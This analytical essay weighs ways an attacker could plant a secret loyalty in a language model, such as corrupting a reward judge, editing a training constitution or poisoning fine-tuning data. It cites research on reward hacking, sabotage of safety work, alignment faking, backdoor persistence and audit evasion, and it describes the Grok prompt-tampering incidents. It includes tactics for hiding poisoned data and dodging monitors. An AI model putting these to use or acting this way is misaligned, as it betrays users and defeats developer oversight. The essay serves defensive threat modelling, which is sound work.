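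A fully secret loyalty would also require the model to behave differently when it expects an audit. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning greatly strengthened a model's tendency to follow company policy only when monitored, although the reward did not favour doing so. But earlier training had given the model the traits behind this tendency, and control models mostly didn't develop it. The tendency also did not carry over to a benchmark about self-preservation, and the model discussed oversight openly in its reasoning. Scores can evidently strengthen this kind of concealment, but it is much less clear that they can create it in a model without those traits.

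### Selecting a character the model already knows

The argument that scores alone could teach the most ambitious kind of loyalty rests on what models learn in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many examples of people who promote an interest while trying to look neutral, including advertisers, propagandists and employees who take bribes. A model that can imitate such people has already learned a good deal about how to serve someone covertly. Further training would then only have to select that character, and a weak signal might be enough to do so.

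Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar with scores alone. They trained o3-mini using a grader that rewarded insecure code, or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these domains also led the model to give malicious or illegal answers to unrelated questions. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that such general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

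The starting policy mattered too. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues did not see this difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written answers, and they suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. This fits the sampling limit, because a judge has fewer malicious answers to reward if the policy rarely writes them.

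*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real training conditions by using coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were known to be exploitable. As the model learned to cheat there, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

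The cheating and the broader misbehaviour emerged during reinforcement learning, but the model had first learned about ways to cheat from synthetic documents or its prompt. That presumably made cheats appear more often in its answers. Someone who controls only the judge can't supply such documents or prompts.

Other reinforcement learning experiments have found smaller effects. Wang and colleagues tested a different o3-mini model, which cheated on about 80% of its coding tasks by the end of training. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, though it became more deceptive about tools it didn't have and more willing to sabotage oversight. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no broad, egregious misalignment after either of their experiments.

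How the model interprets the rewarded behaviour may explain part of the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues sharply reduced the broader misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though it went on cheating. The same rewarded behaviour can therefore lead to different dispositions depending on the prompt, which another team may control. However, Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that synthetic documents presenting such cheating as acceptable did not prevent misalignment in a Llama model.

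### From general misbehaviour to a particular principal

None of these models learned to serve anyone, and serving Tessaly is a much narrower target than misbehaving in general. If a judge rewards recommendations of Tessaly's pumps, the policy could learn to favor the firm, but it could also learn to favor detailed brochures, a certain type of pump, or anything else those bids have in common. The scores can separate these possibilities only if the prompts include cases where they lead to different recommendations, such as tenders in which Tessaly offers a different pump or a poor brochure.

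*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a narrow loyalty to Kim Jong Un but might get a model that supports authoritarian regimes in general, or one that behaves badly in many contexts and so exposes the attack. According to the essay, this is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, because the loyalties in two recent studies behaved as intended. But both studies used supervised fine-tuning, which specifies the desired behaviour far more fully than a score does.

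The best evidence that training can single out a specific person also comes from supervised fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, and the model took on his persona. This probably worked because the model already knew a lot about Hitler. It would know much less about a pump manufacturer, so heads of state and well-known executives should be easier to install as principals. Adopting someone's persona is also different from working out what would help that person in a new situation.

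A loyal model would also need to settle what loyalty means. The essay on schemer motivations raises the question of whether such a model should obey the principal's instructions or pursue the principal's values, and what it should do when the principal changes their mind. The model may also need to recognise the principal to learn their current wishes. An attacker can explain some of this in written examples, but with scores alone they have to convey it through many separate comparisons, each of which depends on the policy having produced a suitable answer. Kwon and colleagues, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, consider it an open question whether any current method can produce a model that chooses for itself when or how to help its principal.

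### Surviving the rest of training

Developers keep training their models after any given run, so a loyalty has to survive later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who installs a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training process. The remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. The essay concludes that the attacker must also teach the model to resist modification, if necessary by pretending to be aligned. An attacker who controls only the scores would find this hard to teach too.

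The closest evidence on how long a loyalty might last concerns an open preference for the United States. Khursheed and colleagues used constitutions instructing the model to be pro-American and to prefer certain cheeses. After training on documents, written answers and a judge's scores, the models almost always chose an American company over a foreign one. Later reinforcement learning often eroded this preference, even when it didn't reward the opposite preference and even when following the constitution still earned rewards. The cheese preferences mostly survived. Khursheed and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they trained only one model on each constitution.

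Broad misbehaviour can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues used only 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. However, when MacDiarmid and colleagues applied ordinary safety training on chat prompts, their model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. A preference for Tessaly in tenders might similarly survive later training that contained no tenders.

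Unlike a single batch of corrupted training data, a compromised judge can reward the preference in every later run if the developer keeps using it, so the loyalty doesn't have to last without reinforcement.

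## What could an altered constitution do that an altered judge could not?

An attacker who corrupts a judge changes which of the policy's answers win. Altering the constitution behind the judge can do the same, and at some developers it would also change the text the policy learns from, because a model guided by the constitution rewrites answers or writes whole training documents. The attacker would then not be limited to rewarding what the policy already writes.

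An altered judge affects only the reward in the formula for the best policy. An altered constitution can also change the reference model, if the policy trained on answers rewritten under that constitution before reinforcement learning began.

Suppose one in every 10,000 of the policy's answers about tenders includes a contract clause that only Tessaly can meet, and the judge gives such answers a bonus of $3\beta$. At the optimum their odds grow about twentyfold, but the clause still appears in only 0.2% of answers. If training on rewritten answers had first raised the starting share to 5%, the same bonus would raise it to about 51%. A run without the penalty, like the one at Meta, has no reference model in its objective, but it still starts from the model that training on rewritten answers produced.

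### One sentence, four kinds of training data

*Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, describes how the company's model Claude uses the text to generate training data. Claude produces material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude.

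In a hypothetical case, someone adds one sentence to a document used in this way, instructing the model to give particular weight to a supplier's record of unbroken service in public hospitals when advising on medical equipment. Tessaly is the only pump maker with a long record of that kind.

| Training data | What the added sentence would contribute | Could a corrupt judge do the same? |
|---|---|---|
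| Material about the constitution | Explanations of why service records matter so much | No, because it writes no training text |
| Relevant conversations | More questions about hospital purchasing | No, because it doesn't choose the prompts |
| Answers that fit the constitution | Advice that leads with the service record, and so with Tessaly | Only if the policy already writes such advice |
| Rankings | Wins for answers that stress service records | Yes |

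The extra conversations may matter as much as the extra text. A judge that favours Tessaly may be given only a handful of hospital tenders to assess in a whole training run. By contrast, a constitution model that writes conversations to illustrate a sentence about medical purchasing will produce relevant prompts itself.

The older method of Bai and colleagues would have handled the same sentence through critique and rewriting. Given an answer that recommended a cheaper rival, the constitution model would object that the answer had neglected the service record, and would then write a version that put Tessaly first. If the four draws from the sixteen principles were independent, any single principle came up at least once for

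$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 23\%$$

of the prompts, or about 42,000 of the 182,831. But those prompts were meant to draw out harmful answers, so a principle about pump suppliers would have changed hardly any of the rewrites. In a pipeline that writes its own conversations to fit the text, that protection goes away.

It's harder to say how much influence one sentence of the constitution has today. The current version is more than 35,000 tokens long, and it's unclear from Anthropic's post how much of it Claude reads when writing a given example.

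Changes to the explanatory material could have the widest effects, and probably the least predictable ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes the model's broader understanding of who it is. For instance, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule about service records could likewise teach it a general respect for incumbents or a liking for Tessaly, and the attacker wouldn't get to choose which.

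The pro-American constitution that Khursheed and colleagues used gives some evidence that a written principle can make a model prefer certain companies. But the preference was explicit and covered a whole country's firms. The models also learned from a judge's scores, so the result doesn't isolate the documents' effect. Nobody seems to have published a test that alters one principle to favour a named party and measures the effect on the finished policy.

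OpenAI publishes a comparable text, the Model Spec, and trains reasoning models on written specifications with a method called deliberative alignment. A model answers prompts that include the relevant rules and works through those rules in its reasoning. A judge given the same rules selects the good examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the policy on the reasoning and answers, so that the policy learns to recall the rules without being given them. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a judge that has the rules. An altered rule would therefore affect both the training examples and the judge's scores, but the policy would also learn to cite the rule in its reasoning, where a monitor might notice it.

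An altered constitution gives an attacker more power than an altered judge, but it also makes the attack easier to detect, because the constitution model leaves sentences that someone can search and read rather than a file of numbers.

### Who reads the text?

Anthropic has released its constitution in full for anyone to use, partly, it says, so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. Customers, competitors and journalists could read any sentence in it that favoured Tessaly.

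Anthropic's constitution had already shaped a production model before the public could read it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the document's main author, confirmed that the company had used it in training. So a developer can train a widely used model on principles that no outsider has seen. But a model trained directly on a text may also repeat it to a user, a risk that an attacker who corrupts only a judge doesn't run.

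Askell wrote most of the constitution, colleagues wrote other parts, and Anthropic says several Claude models contributed. A model already loyal to somebody could in principle influence the text used to train its successors.

Fewer people read the more specific texts. Anthropic also writes guidelines for particular subjects, some of which may be "used primarily during training without broad publication". It expects most of them to be mundane and wants all of them to be explicable from the public principles. That requirement limits what the guidelines can say, but only loosely. For example, Anthropic mentions guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. Such guidance could shift a model's answers about a company or a border dispute without naming the company or the parties to the dispute. Anthropic also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution.

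Judge prompts and rubrics are even more obscure. Users can sometimes extract a system prompt, but a judge prompt never reaches them. Even system prompts are mostly unpublished. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency about them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their frontier systems, while Anthropic and xAI shared theirs at least in part. An attacker who wanted to state a preference in plain words would do better to put it in the template a model uses to write the rubrics than in the constitution, because the template has a wide effect and few people read it.

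Publication also protects people only if the developer uses the text it publishes. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison could not find that line in the company's published prompt history, and he criticised the company for updating that history by hand. Users can at least try to make a model reveal its current system prompt, but they have to trust that its training data came from the published constitution.

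### A clause in plain words and a hidden one

Banerjee rates subverting AI feedback as a highly plausible way to instil a secret loyalty, and subverting human feedback as implausible. An attacker can corrupt AI feedback by editing a document, but to corrupt human feedback they would have to do an enormous amount of labelling or bribe anonymous workers, who would probably leave a paper trail. However, Banerjee describes the ratings as "based on vibes", and both versions of the AI feedback attack in the same analysis look harder than a "high" plausibility rating suggests.

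In the simpler version, the attacker writes the loyalty into the constitution in plain language. Banerjee notes that this works only if the text stays private or only the attacker's allies can see it. This rules out a published constitution but not an internal guideline or a judge prompt, particularly if the attacker is an executive whose subordinates don't expect a reason for every instruction.

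The constitution model might object too. Anthropic wants Claude to push back when the company asks for something unethical, and to feel free to refuse. A model trained this way could refuse an order to favour Tessaly in secret. It is less clear whether it would refuse if the order appeared in the document it is supposed to treat as authoritative, but a fairly small experiment could test this.

The other version uses steganography to conceal the clause inside text that looks ordinary, so colleagues could read the constitution without noticing it. Banerjee points out that the attacker would probably have to train a model to recognise the hidden message first, because an untampered model would detect only the ordinary text.

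This requirement removes most of the appeal. The attacker would have to corrupt a model and get the developer to adopt it as the constitution model. That model could then slant its rewrites and rankings without any help from the constitution. The hidden clause would trigger a backdoor that the attacker had already installed, and it would give investigators a second altered object to find. An editor who rephrased the passage or an engineer who upgraded the constitution model could also accidentally stop the trigger from working. Banerjee's high rating seems right for a plain clause in a document with very few readers, but too high for a hidden clause in a document that everyone can read.

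### A sentence that nobody would object to

Neither of these versions covers the sentence about service records, which conceals no message and names nobody. It could go into a published constitution and stay there, since a reviewer would probably approve it. Hospitals do care whether a supplier will still provide support in ten years.

Whether the sentence amounts to a secret loyalty depends on facts outside the text. If the drafter consulted hospital buyers, has no connection with Tessaly and would give the same reasons in public, the sentence is an ordinary policy choice that happens to benefit one firm, as nearly every rule about quality does. If the drafter chose service records because only Tessaly has a long one, and concealed that reason, then someone has intentionally steered the model towards an undisclosed party's interests. Publishing the sentence doesn't fix this, because readers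 can see what the model values but not that the value was chosen to benefit Tessaly.

Anthropic's constitution gives Anthropic more trust than the businesses and users Claude serves, and it acknowledges that the company's guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints and reputation. Because customers can read this, such open self-interest differs from a secret loyalty.

Arguably, the slanted sentence is not a secret loyalty at all. A policy that learned exactly the sentence's rule would favour service records, so it would recommend any rival with a better one. It would also pass a matched-principal test, since two bids that differ only in the supplier's name have the same service record. The loyalty would be the drafter's, and would become the model's only if training extended the preference from the record to the name. That could happen if Tessaly were the firm in nearly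 all the examples, much as the reward models in *Best-of-Venom* generalised a preference to unseen comparisons.

So the version most likely to pass review also gives the attacker the least control over the model. It can tilt a market whose facts the drafter knows in advance, but it can't direct the policy to protect Tessaly when those facts change, or to obey Tessaly's managers. To keep the benefit, the drafter would have to revise the sentence whenever a rival caught up. An investigator would learn more from a series of revisions that tracked one firm's fortunes than from any single edit, because an honest drafter would have no reason to preserve Tessaly's lead.

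### What happened at xAI

The closest public examples of someone altering a model's written instructions in favour of particular people involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In the two clear cases, someone changed the system prompt rather than a text used in training.

In February 2025 users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system worked, since xAI had left its prompts open to users.

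If his account is right, one employee could, without anyone's approval, change what a production model told the public about two named men. That makes it easier to believe that one person could alter a training text. The quick recovery is less reassuring, because users could read the instruction while seeing its effect, and xAI could undo it by deleting a line. After a training run on an altered constitution, restoring the old text would not change the weights, so the developer would have to retrain the policy or go back to an earlier copy.

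On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's code review. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

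This case is more informative about approval rules than the February one, because xAI had a review process and somebody got around it. It provides little evidence about loyalty, since xAI did not name the person or explain the motive, and the change was so clumsy that users noticed it almost at once. An instruction that only influenced close calls might have lasted much longer.

Grok 4's behaviour in July 2025 looks the most like a loyalty but has the weakest link to tampering. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on it, noted in its reasoning that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel". Willison, who published the reasoning, cautioned that the same prompt can give different results at different times. In *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views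 before answering questions*, the Journal quotes Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, as saying that earlier oddities came from system prompt changes but this one seemed "baked into the core".

According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then looked up what the company or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI called this one of "a couple of issues" it had found. Kwon and colleagues say the company acknowledged unintended behaviour, which is a fair reading, though xAI's quoted statement doesn't use the word "unintended".

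If that account is right, nobody installed the deference, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition of a secret loyalty. It was also visible to anyone who opened the model's reasoning. Outsiders can't check the account because xAI has not released the training data, but it is plausible. It suggests that a constitution that tells a model who made it and who is responsible for it might produce more deference than its writers asked for. Anthropic's constitution guards against this by telling Claude not to defer to the company blindly. An attacker could weaken such a passage without adding any mention of a principal.

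xAI's remedy was to add a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A new line in the prompt can suppress a habit, but it doesn't remove the habit from the weights.

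## Would direct fine-tuning serve an attacker better?

Direct fine-tuning would probably be better for an attacker who wants a precise loyalty. It trains the policy itself on written examples of the wanted behaviour. Researchers have used it to install a loyalty to one politician that affects the model in one kind of conversation and almost nowhere else. None of the judge experiments described so far achieved anything that specific. An attacker might still prefer to compromise a judge, because its scores act inside a training run that the developer has already approved, and the developer may use the same judge again.

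### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to take extreme, harmful action on a particular politician's behalf. The models were trained to do this when there was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician.

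The training data consisted of 60,237 machine-written conversations of three kinds. In some, the condition held and the model encouraged the user. In others, the conversation looked similar but lacked the condition, and the model refused. In the rest, the user was just as extreme on behalf of a different politician, and the model again refused. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept the fine-tuned model's everyday answers almost unchanged.

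Lamerton and Roger then tested the models on new conversations, written by an AI model that hadn't written any of the training data. The activation rate is the share of suitable conversations in which the model encouraged the user. The two selectivity figures are the shares of unsuitable conversations in which the model did not encourage the user.

| Model | Activation rate | Selectivity, condition missing | Selectivity, wrong politician |
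|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, trained without refusals | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

An AI grader produced these figures. It agreed with hand labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five of its mistakes were false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

The last row shows how much of the precision came from the refusals. Without them, the model also encouraged supporters of other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal. It encouraged users in 39% of the conversations where they wanted to act against the principal. It seems to have learned to respond to extreme talk about this politician, whichever side the user was on.

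An attacker who fine-tunes directly can write such counterexamples. To keep a loyalty to Tessaly from spreading to similar pump makers, they would add training examples of tenders in which the assistant treats those firms fairly. An attacker who controls only the judge depends on the prompts and the policy to supply them.

This precision takes a lot of data. Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to install an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed sentence about the politician. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 training samples, whereas the loyalty took the full set of roughly 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. But the backdoor also had a much simpler condition to recognise, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

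Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) also found in *Malice in Agentland* that installing a fixed trigger takes few poisoned examples. Adding 100 poisoned demonstrations to about 4,000 clean ones made a tool-using agent leak private data 97% of the time when the trigger appeared, while adding 40 had no effect.

### How much the auditors had to know

Lamerton and Roger audited their models without looking at the weights, and varied what the auditor knew. They asked the model about its loyalty directly, began its answer for it, began a page of private notes for it, had it continue text outside the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each model gave 150 answers at each level of auditor knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, after a check by hand.

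| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The zeros in the third row are the most worrying result, because those auditors knew what kind of conversation to look for and still found nothing. The 3.3% in the fourth row is less bleak than it seems, because it means five of 150 answers revealed the loyalty, and one is enough to expose it if somebody recognises it. The untrained models never produced such an answer, although the AI grader raised many false alarms that people had to sort out by hand.

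They also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until they gave it both the principal and the condition. Human reviewers then found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but also in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. This suggests that some of Petri's scenarios could draw harmful encouragement from a small model with no loyalty.

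Lamerton and Roger helped address this problem with a matched-principal test, repeating the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures, but this difference disappeared when Petri was given the name without the condition.

An auditor could test every pairing of a plausible principal with a plausible condition. Banerjee counts 25 high-priority principals, so with 40 possible conditions and 20 conversations per pairing, the auditor would need 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search prohibitive, but a frontier company could probably run 20,000 conversations. The search would still fail if the right condition were not among the 40.

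### What the training data gives away

An obvious weakness of direct fine-tuning is that people can read the training examples. Lamerton and Roger tested whether an attacker could hide them among ordinary chat logs. Poisoned conversations made up about 65% of the original training mix, but only 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% in three further runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. The loyalty still activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations, with selectivity of at least 98.5%. It was also harder to find. Even auditors who knew the principal got at most one revealing answer out of 150.

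But the model in each of the three runs was trained on poisoned conversations about 48,000 times. Lamerton and Roger lowered the percentage by adding clean data, so the 3.125% run had around 1.5 million training exposures in total. The result shows that a large dataset can hide a large attack, but not that a few examples would be enough to install a loyalty.

To test whether a developer could spot the poisoned data, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each mix for how concerning they were. Of the conversations given the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mix, three of five in the 6.25% mix, and one of three in the 3.125% mix. These counts are tiny, but the samples should contain only about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably caught between a third and a half of them. At that rate it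 would flag thousands of poisoned conversations across a whole dataset, and Lamerton and Roger note that a single one could start an investigation.

I expect a monitor would do much worse on Tessaly, because a well-argued recommendation of a pump doesn't alarm readers the way a conversation encouraging political violence does.

Banerjee and Aarne also point to Phantom Transfer, an attack in which a model with exact information about how the poisoning worked still failed to filter it out. Boisvert and colleagues screened their poisoned tool-use demonstrations with four safety models. The best model caught 7.8% of the poisoned demonstrations and also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones.

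A compromised judge leaves no planted text to screen, only slightly skewed scores and the altered judge itself.

### Getting the altered model into use

An employee who fine-tunes a private copy of the company's model ends up with a loyal model that no customer uses. Banerjee considers this the main obstacle and the cost of training a minor one. He estimates that teaching a model a simple backdoor takes about 10 million tokens, which costs around $30 at a commercial fine-tuning price. Even if a sophisticated loyalty cost a hundred times as much, the total would be only about $3,000.

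The attacker then has to get the copy deployed. One way is to overwrite the stored weights of the official model, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. A developer that cryptographically signs each saved version can detect the replacement. The other way is to persuade colleagues to release the copy. Banerjee guesses that this is easier, but the copy would have to be better than the current model in some way they care about, so the attacker would have to make a technical advance as well as instill the loyalty.

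A compromised judge largely avoids this obstacle because it scores answers in the training run whose model the developer already plans to release. Someone still has to choose the altered judge for that run, but that choice probably attracts far less attention than choosing a flagship model, and the person who maintains the judge may well be the one who makes it.

Direct fine-tuning doesn't always require a private copy. An insider who can add examples to the approved run's fine-tuning data has no selection problem, and neither does a supplier whose model the developer adopts as a starting point. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, mention that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, another company's model. They don't suggest that anyone tampered with Kimi K2.5, but the practice gives suppliers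 an opportunity to tamper.

Even an outsider can sometimes tamper with fine-tuning data. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in web pages and tools that a model used while recording demonstrations. The agents they trained on those demonstrations leaked data in 92% to 100% of tests where the same instructions appeared again.

The comparison therefore needs separate columns for the two forms of direct fine-tuning.

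| | Private copy of the policy | Examples added to the approved run | Compromised judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights and some computing time, then a way to get the copy released | The fine-tuning data, or a source that feeds it | The judge's weights, prompt or training data |
| Precision | High, because the attacker writes the behaviour and its exceptions | High, if enough examples get through | Lower, because the judge can only score what the policy writes, on prompts that others choose |
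| Evidence in data and logs | Training jobs and files on company machines, but nothing in the official data | Readable examples in the official data | Skewed scores and an altered judge, but no planted text |
| Chance of reaching the deployed model | Low | High | High, if the run uses this judge and has suitable prompts |
| Survival of later training | Mixed results for backdoors, unmeasured for loyalties | The same, with more of the run still to come | Unmeasured in these experiments |
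| Reuse on successor models | None, unless the loyal model helps to train them | Yes, if the developer reuses the data | Yes, if the developer reuses the judge |

### Does later training remove the change?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As Zhan and colleagues describe it, a backdoor that made a model write vulnerable code stayed active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. A preference model scored those answers, so uncompromised feedback had failed to remove a backdoor that fine-tuning had installed.

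Boisvert and colleagues found the same with GRPO. They took an agent that leaked data when a trigger appeared and trained it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, its completion rate on test tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate when triggered had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, whose ordinary performance recovered during reinforcement learning while the backdoor stayed about as strong.

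If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, the policy never shows the hidden behaviour, so no score can penalise it. Training can then change the behaviour only as a side effect of other updates. Even if the trigger did appear, a reward for finishing the task would not penalise an agent that finished it and also leaked the data.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples has given less consistent results. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after thousands of clean examples. Zhan and colleagues installed backdoors in three coding models, and their success rates fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% after 3,000 clean updates. Another 150 steps of reinforcement learning barely changed the rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. The two studies used different tasks and amounts of clean training, and neither study explains why the results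 disagree. An attacker can also do extra work on the model before its release to help the backdoor survive clean training, which raised the surviving rate in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%.

All of these were backdoors with fixed triggers. A policy that favours Tessaly in every tender shows the favouritism whenever a tender comes up in training, so an honest judge that recognises it can train it away. A loyalty with a rare activation condition gives later training fewer chances to correct it. This is an advantage for direct fine-tuning, which can teach a rare condition much more easily than a judge can. But Lamerton and Roger didn't train their loyal models any further, so their work doesn't show how long the loyalty would last.

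*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attack has the best chance at the very end of training, when no further training follows to erode the loyalty, but adds that frontier models keep receiving updates after release. An attacker who inserts a loyalty once therefore can't count on any training stage being the last.

### Does a judge renew the loyalty?

There is no obvious reason why a preference learned from scores should be more durable than one learned from examples. The argument that feedback attacks last longer depends on repetition. Let $s_n$ be the share of relevant cases in which the model favours the principal after round $n$ of training. If a fraction $\rho$ of the favouritism survives each round and the judge adds $g$ every time, then

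$$s_{n+1} = \rho\,s_n + g.$$

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model directly once, producing 70% loyalty, while a compromised judge adds 10 percentage points ($g$) every round. If a fifth of the loyalty survives each round ($\rho = 0.2$), the direct loyalty falls from 70% to 14% and then 2.8%. The loyalty from the judge rises from 10% to 12% and then 12.4%, and levels off at $g/(1-\rho)$, or 12.5%. If the developer starts again from a newly pretrained network, $\rho$ is zero, so the direct loyalty disappears and the judge restores 10%. If nearly all the loyalty survives, as in Boisvert and colleagues' reinforcement-learning test, the direct loyalty stays higher for many rounds.

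The numbers are made up, but they illustrate that the claim holds only if later training substantially erodes the loyalty and the developer keeps using the judge. The second condition is doubtful because policies learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which gives developers a reason to replace it. A replacement might inherit the preference if it learned from the old judge's grades.

A developer that reuses a poisoned fine-tuning dataset would also reinstall the loyalty in each new model, probably more precisely than a compromised judge would. The claim that a compromised judge has a more lasting effect therefore holds up reasonably well in comparison with tampering with a single copy of a model, but much less well in comparison with poisoning the data. An altered judge that stays in use for three generations of models also gives investigators more time to find it, and a pattern shared by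 all three models would point towards it.

A loyal model could also renew the loyalty by tampering with the training of its successors. But according to Banerjee, it would need, among other things, the skills of a junior engineer and researcher, the ability to carry out a project from start to finish, and an understanding of how the company monitors its systems. The first model to meet these requirements would probably only barely meet them, and might need so much time and computing power that someone would notice. Banerjee therefore expects an attacker to wait for the next generation of models.

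The model's loyalty would also need to include the aim of passing that loyalty on. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger installed affects one kind of conversation and doesn't include this aim. A judge needs neither the aim nor the skills, because it only has to keep giving Tessaly's answers slightly higher scores.

Davidson's note for Forethought describes a cruder possibility where an insider has a password that makes the company's models obey without their usual refusals. The insider could have such a model slip untracked data into its successor's training, and use the same password to stop AI monitors that might otherwise report it. This backdoor is not itself a loyalty to any particular person, but it would help whoever held the password to install one in the next model.

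### Using both

The two routes complement each other, because fine-tuning examples can introduce answers that the model would otherwise rarely produce for the judge to reward. An attacker might add too few examples to install the loyalty alone and use the judge to reinforce the behavior they introduce. *Best-of-Venom* combined corrupted fine-tuning text with a corrupted reward model in roughly this way, though only to promote a name. Forethought's summary of the research agenda lists poisoning at several stages among the attacks that still need testing.

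The judge might also be used to protect an existing loyalty, which could be easier than creating one. If honest feedback would gradually remove a fine-tuned preference for Tessaly, a judge that ignored the preference could help it survive. This would require a smaller change to the judge than making it reward the preference, and it might be harder to notice.

Direct fine-tuning could also lead to compromised feedback without further action by the attacker. Anthropic, for example, has Claude rank answers for training later versions of Claude. If an attacker had made a model loyal by direct fine-tuning and the developer then used it as a judge, it would plausibly prefer answers that favour its principal. The loyalty might weaken with each transfer, however. In *Behavioral Canaries*, a policy picked up only about a fifth of its reward model's conditional preference, and two transfers at that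 rate would leave about 4%.

An attacker who combines the routes needs access in two places and leaves evidence in both. For a junior employee, this could easily double the number of people who might notice something. An executive with authority over both teams would have less trouble getting access.

### Which attacker would choose which?

Direct fine-tuning would better serve an attacker who needs a loyalty that produces a specific action under a rare condition, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants vulnerable code only in one government's software. This attacker would do best with an agent who can add to the fine-tuning data, or with control over a model that the developer adopts as its starting point. A private copy is much less useful unless the attacker can also carry out a swap.

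A maintainer who controls the judge but has no access to the fine-tuning data would choose to compromise the judge, mainly because it is what they control. This approach suits a modest aim, such as a slight preference for Tessaly in close tenders, when the policy already recommends the firm fairly often and the prompts already include procurement. For a more ambitious aim, the maintainer probably needs an accomplice.

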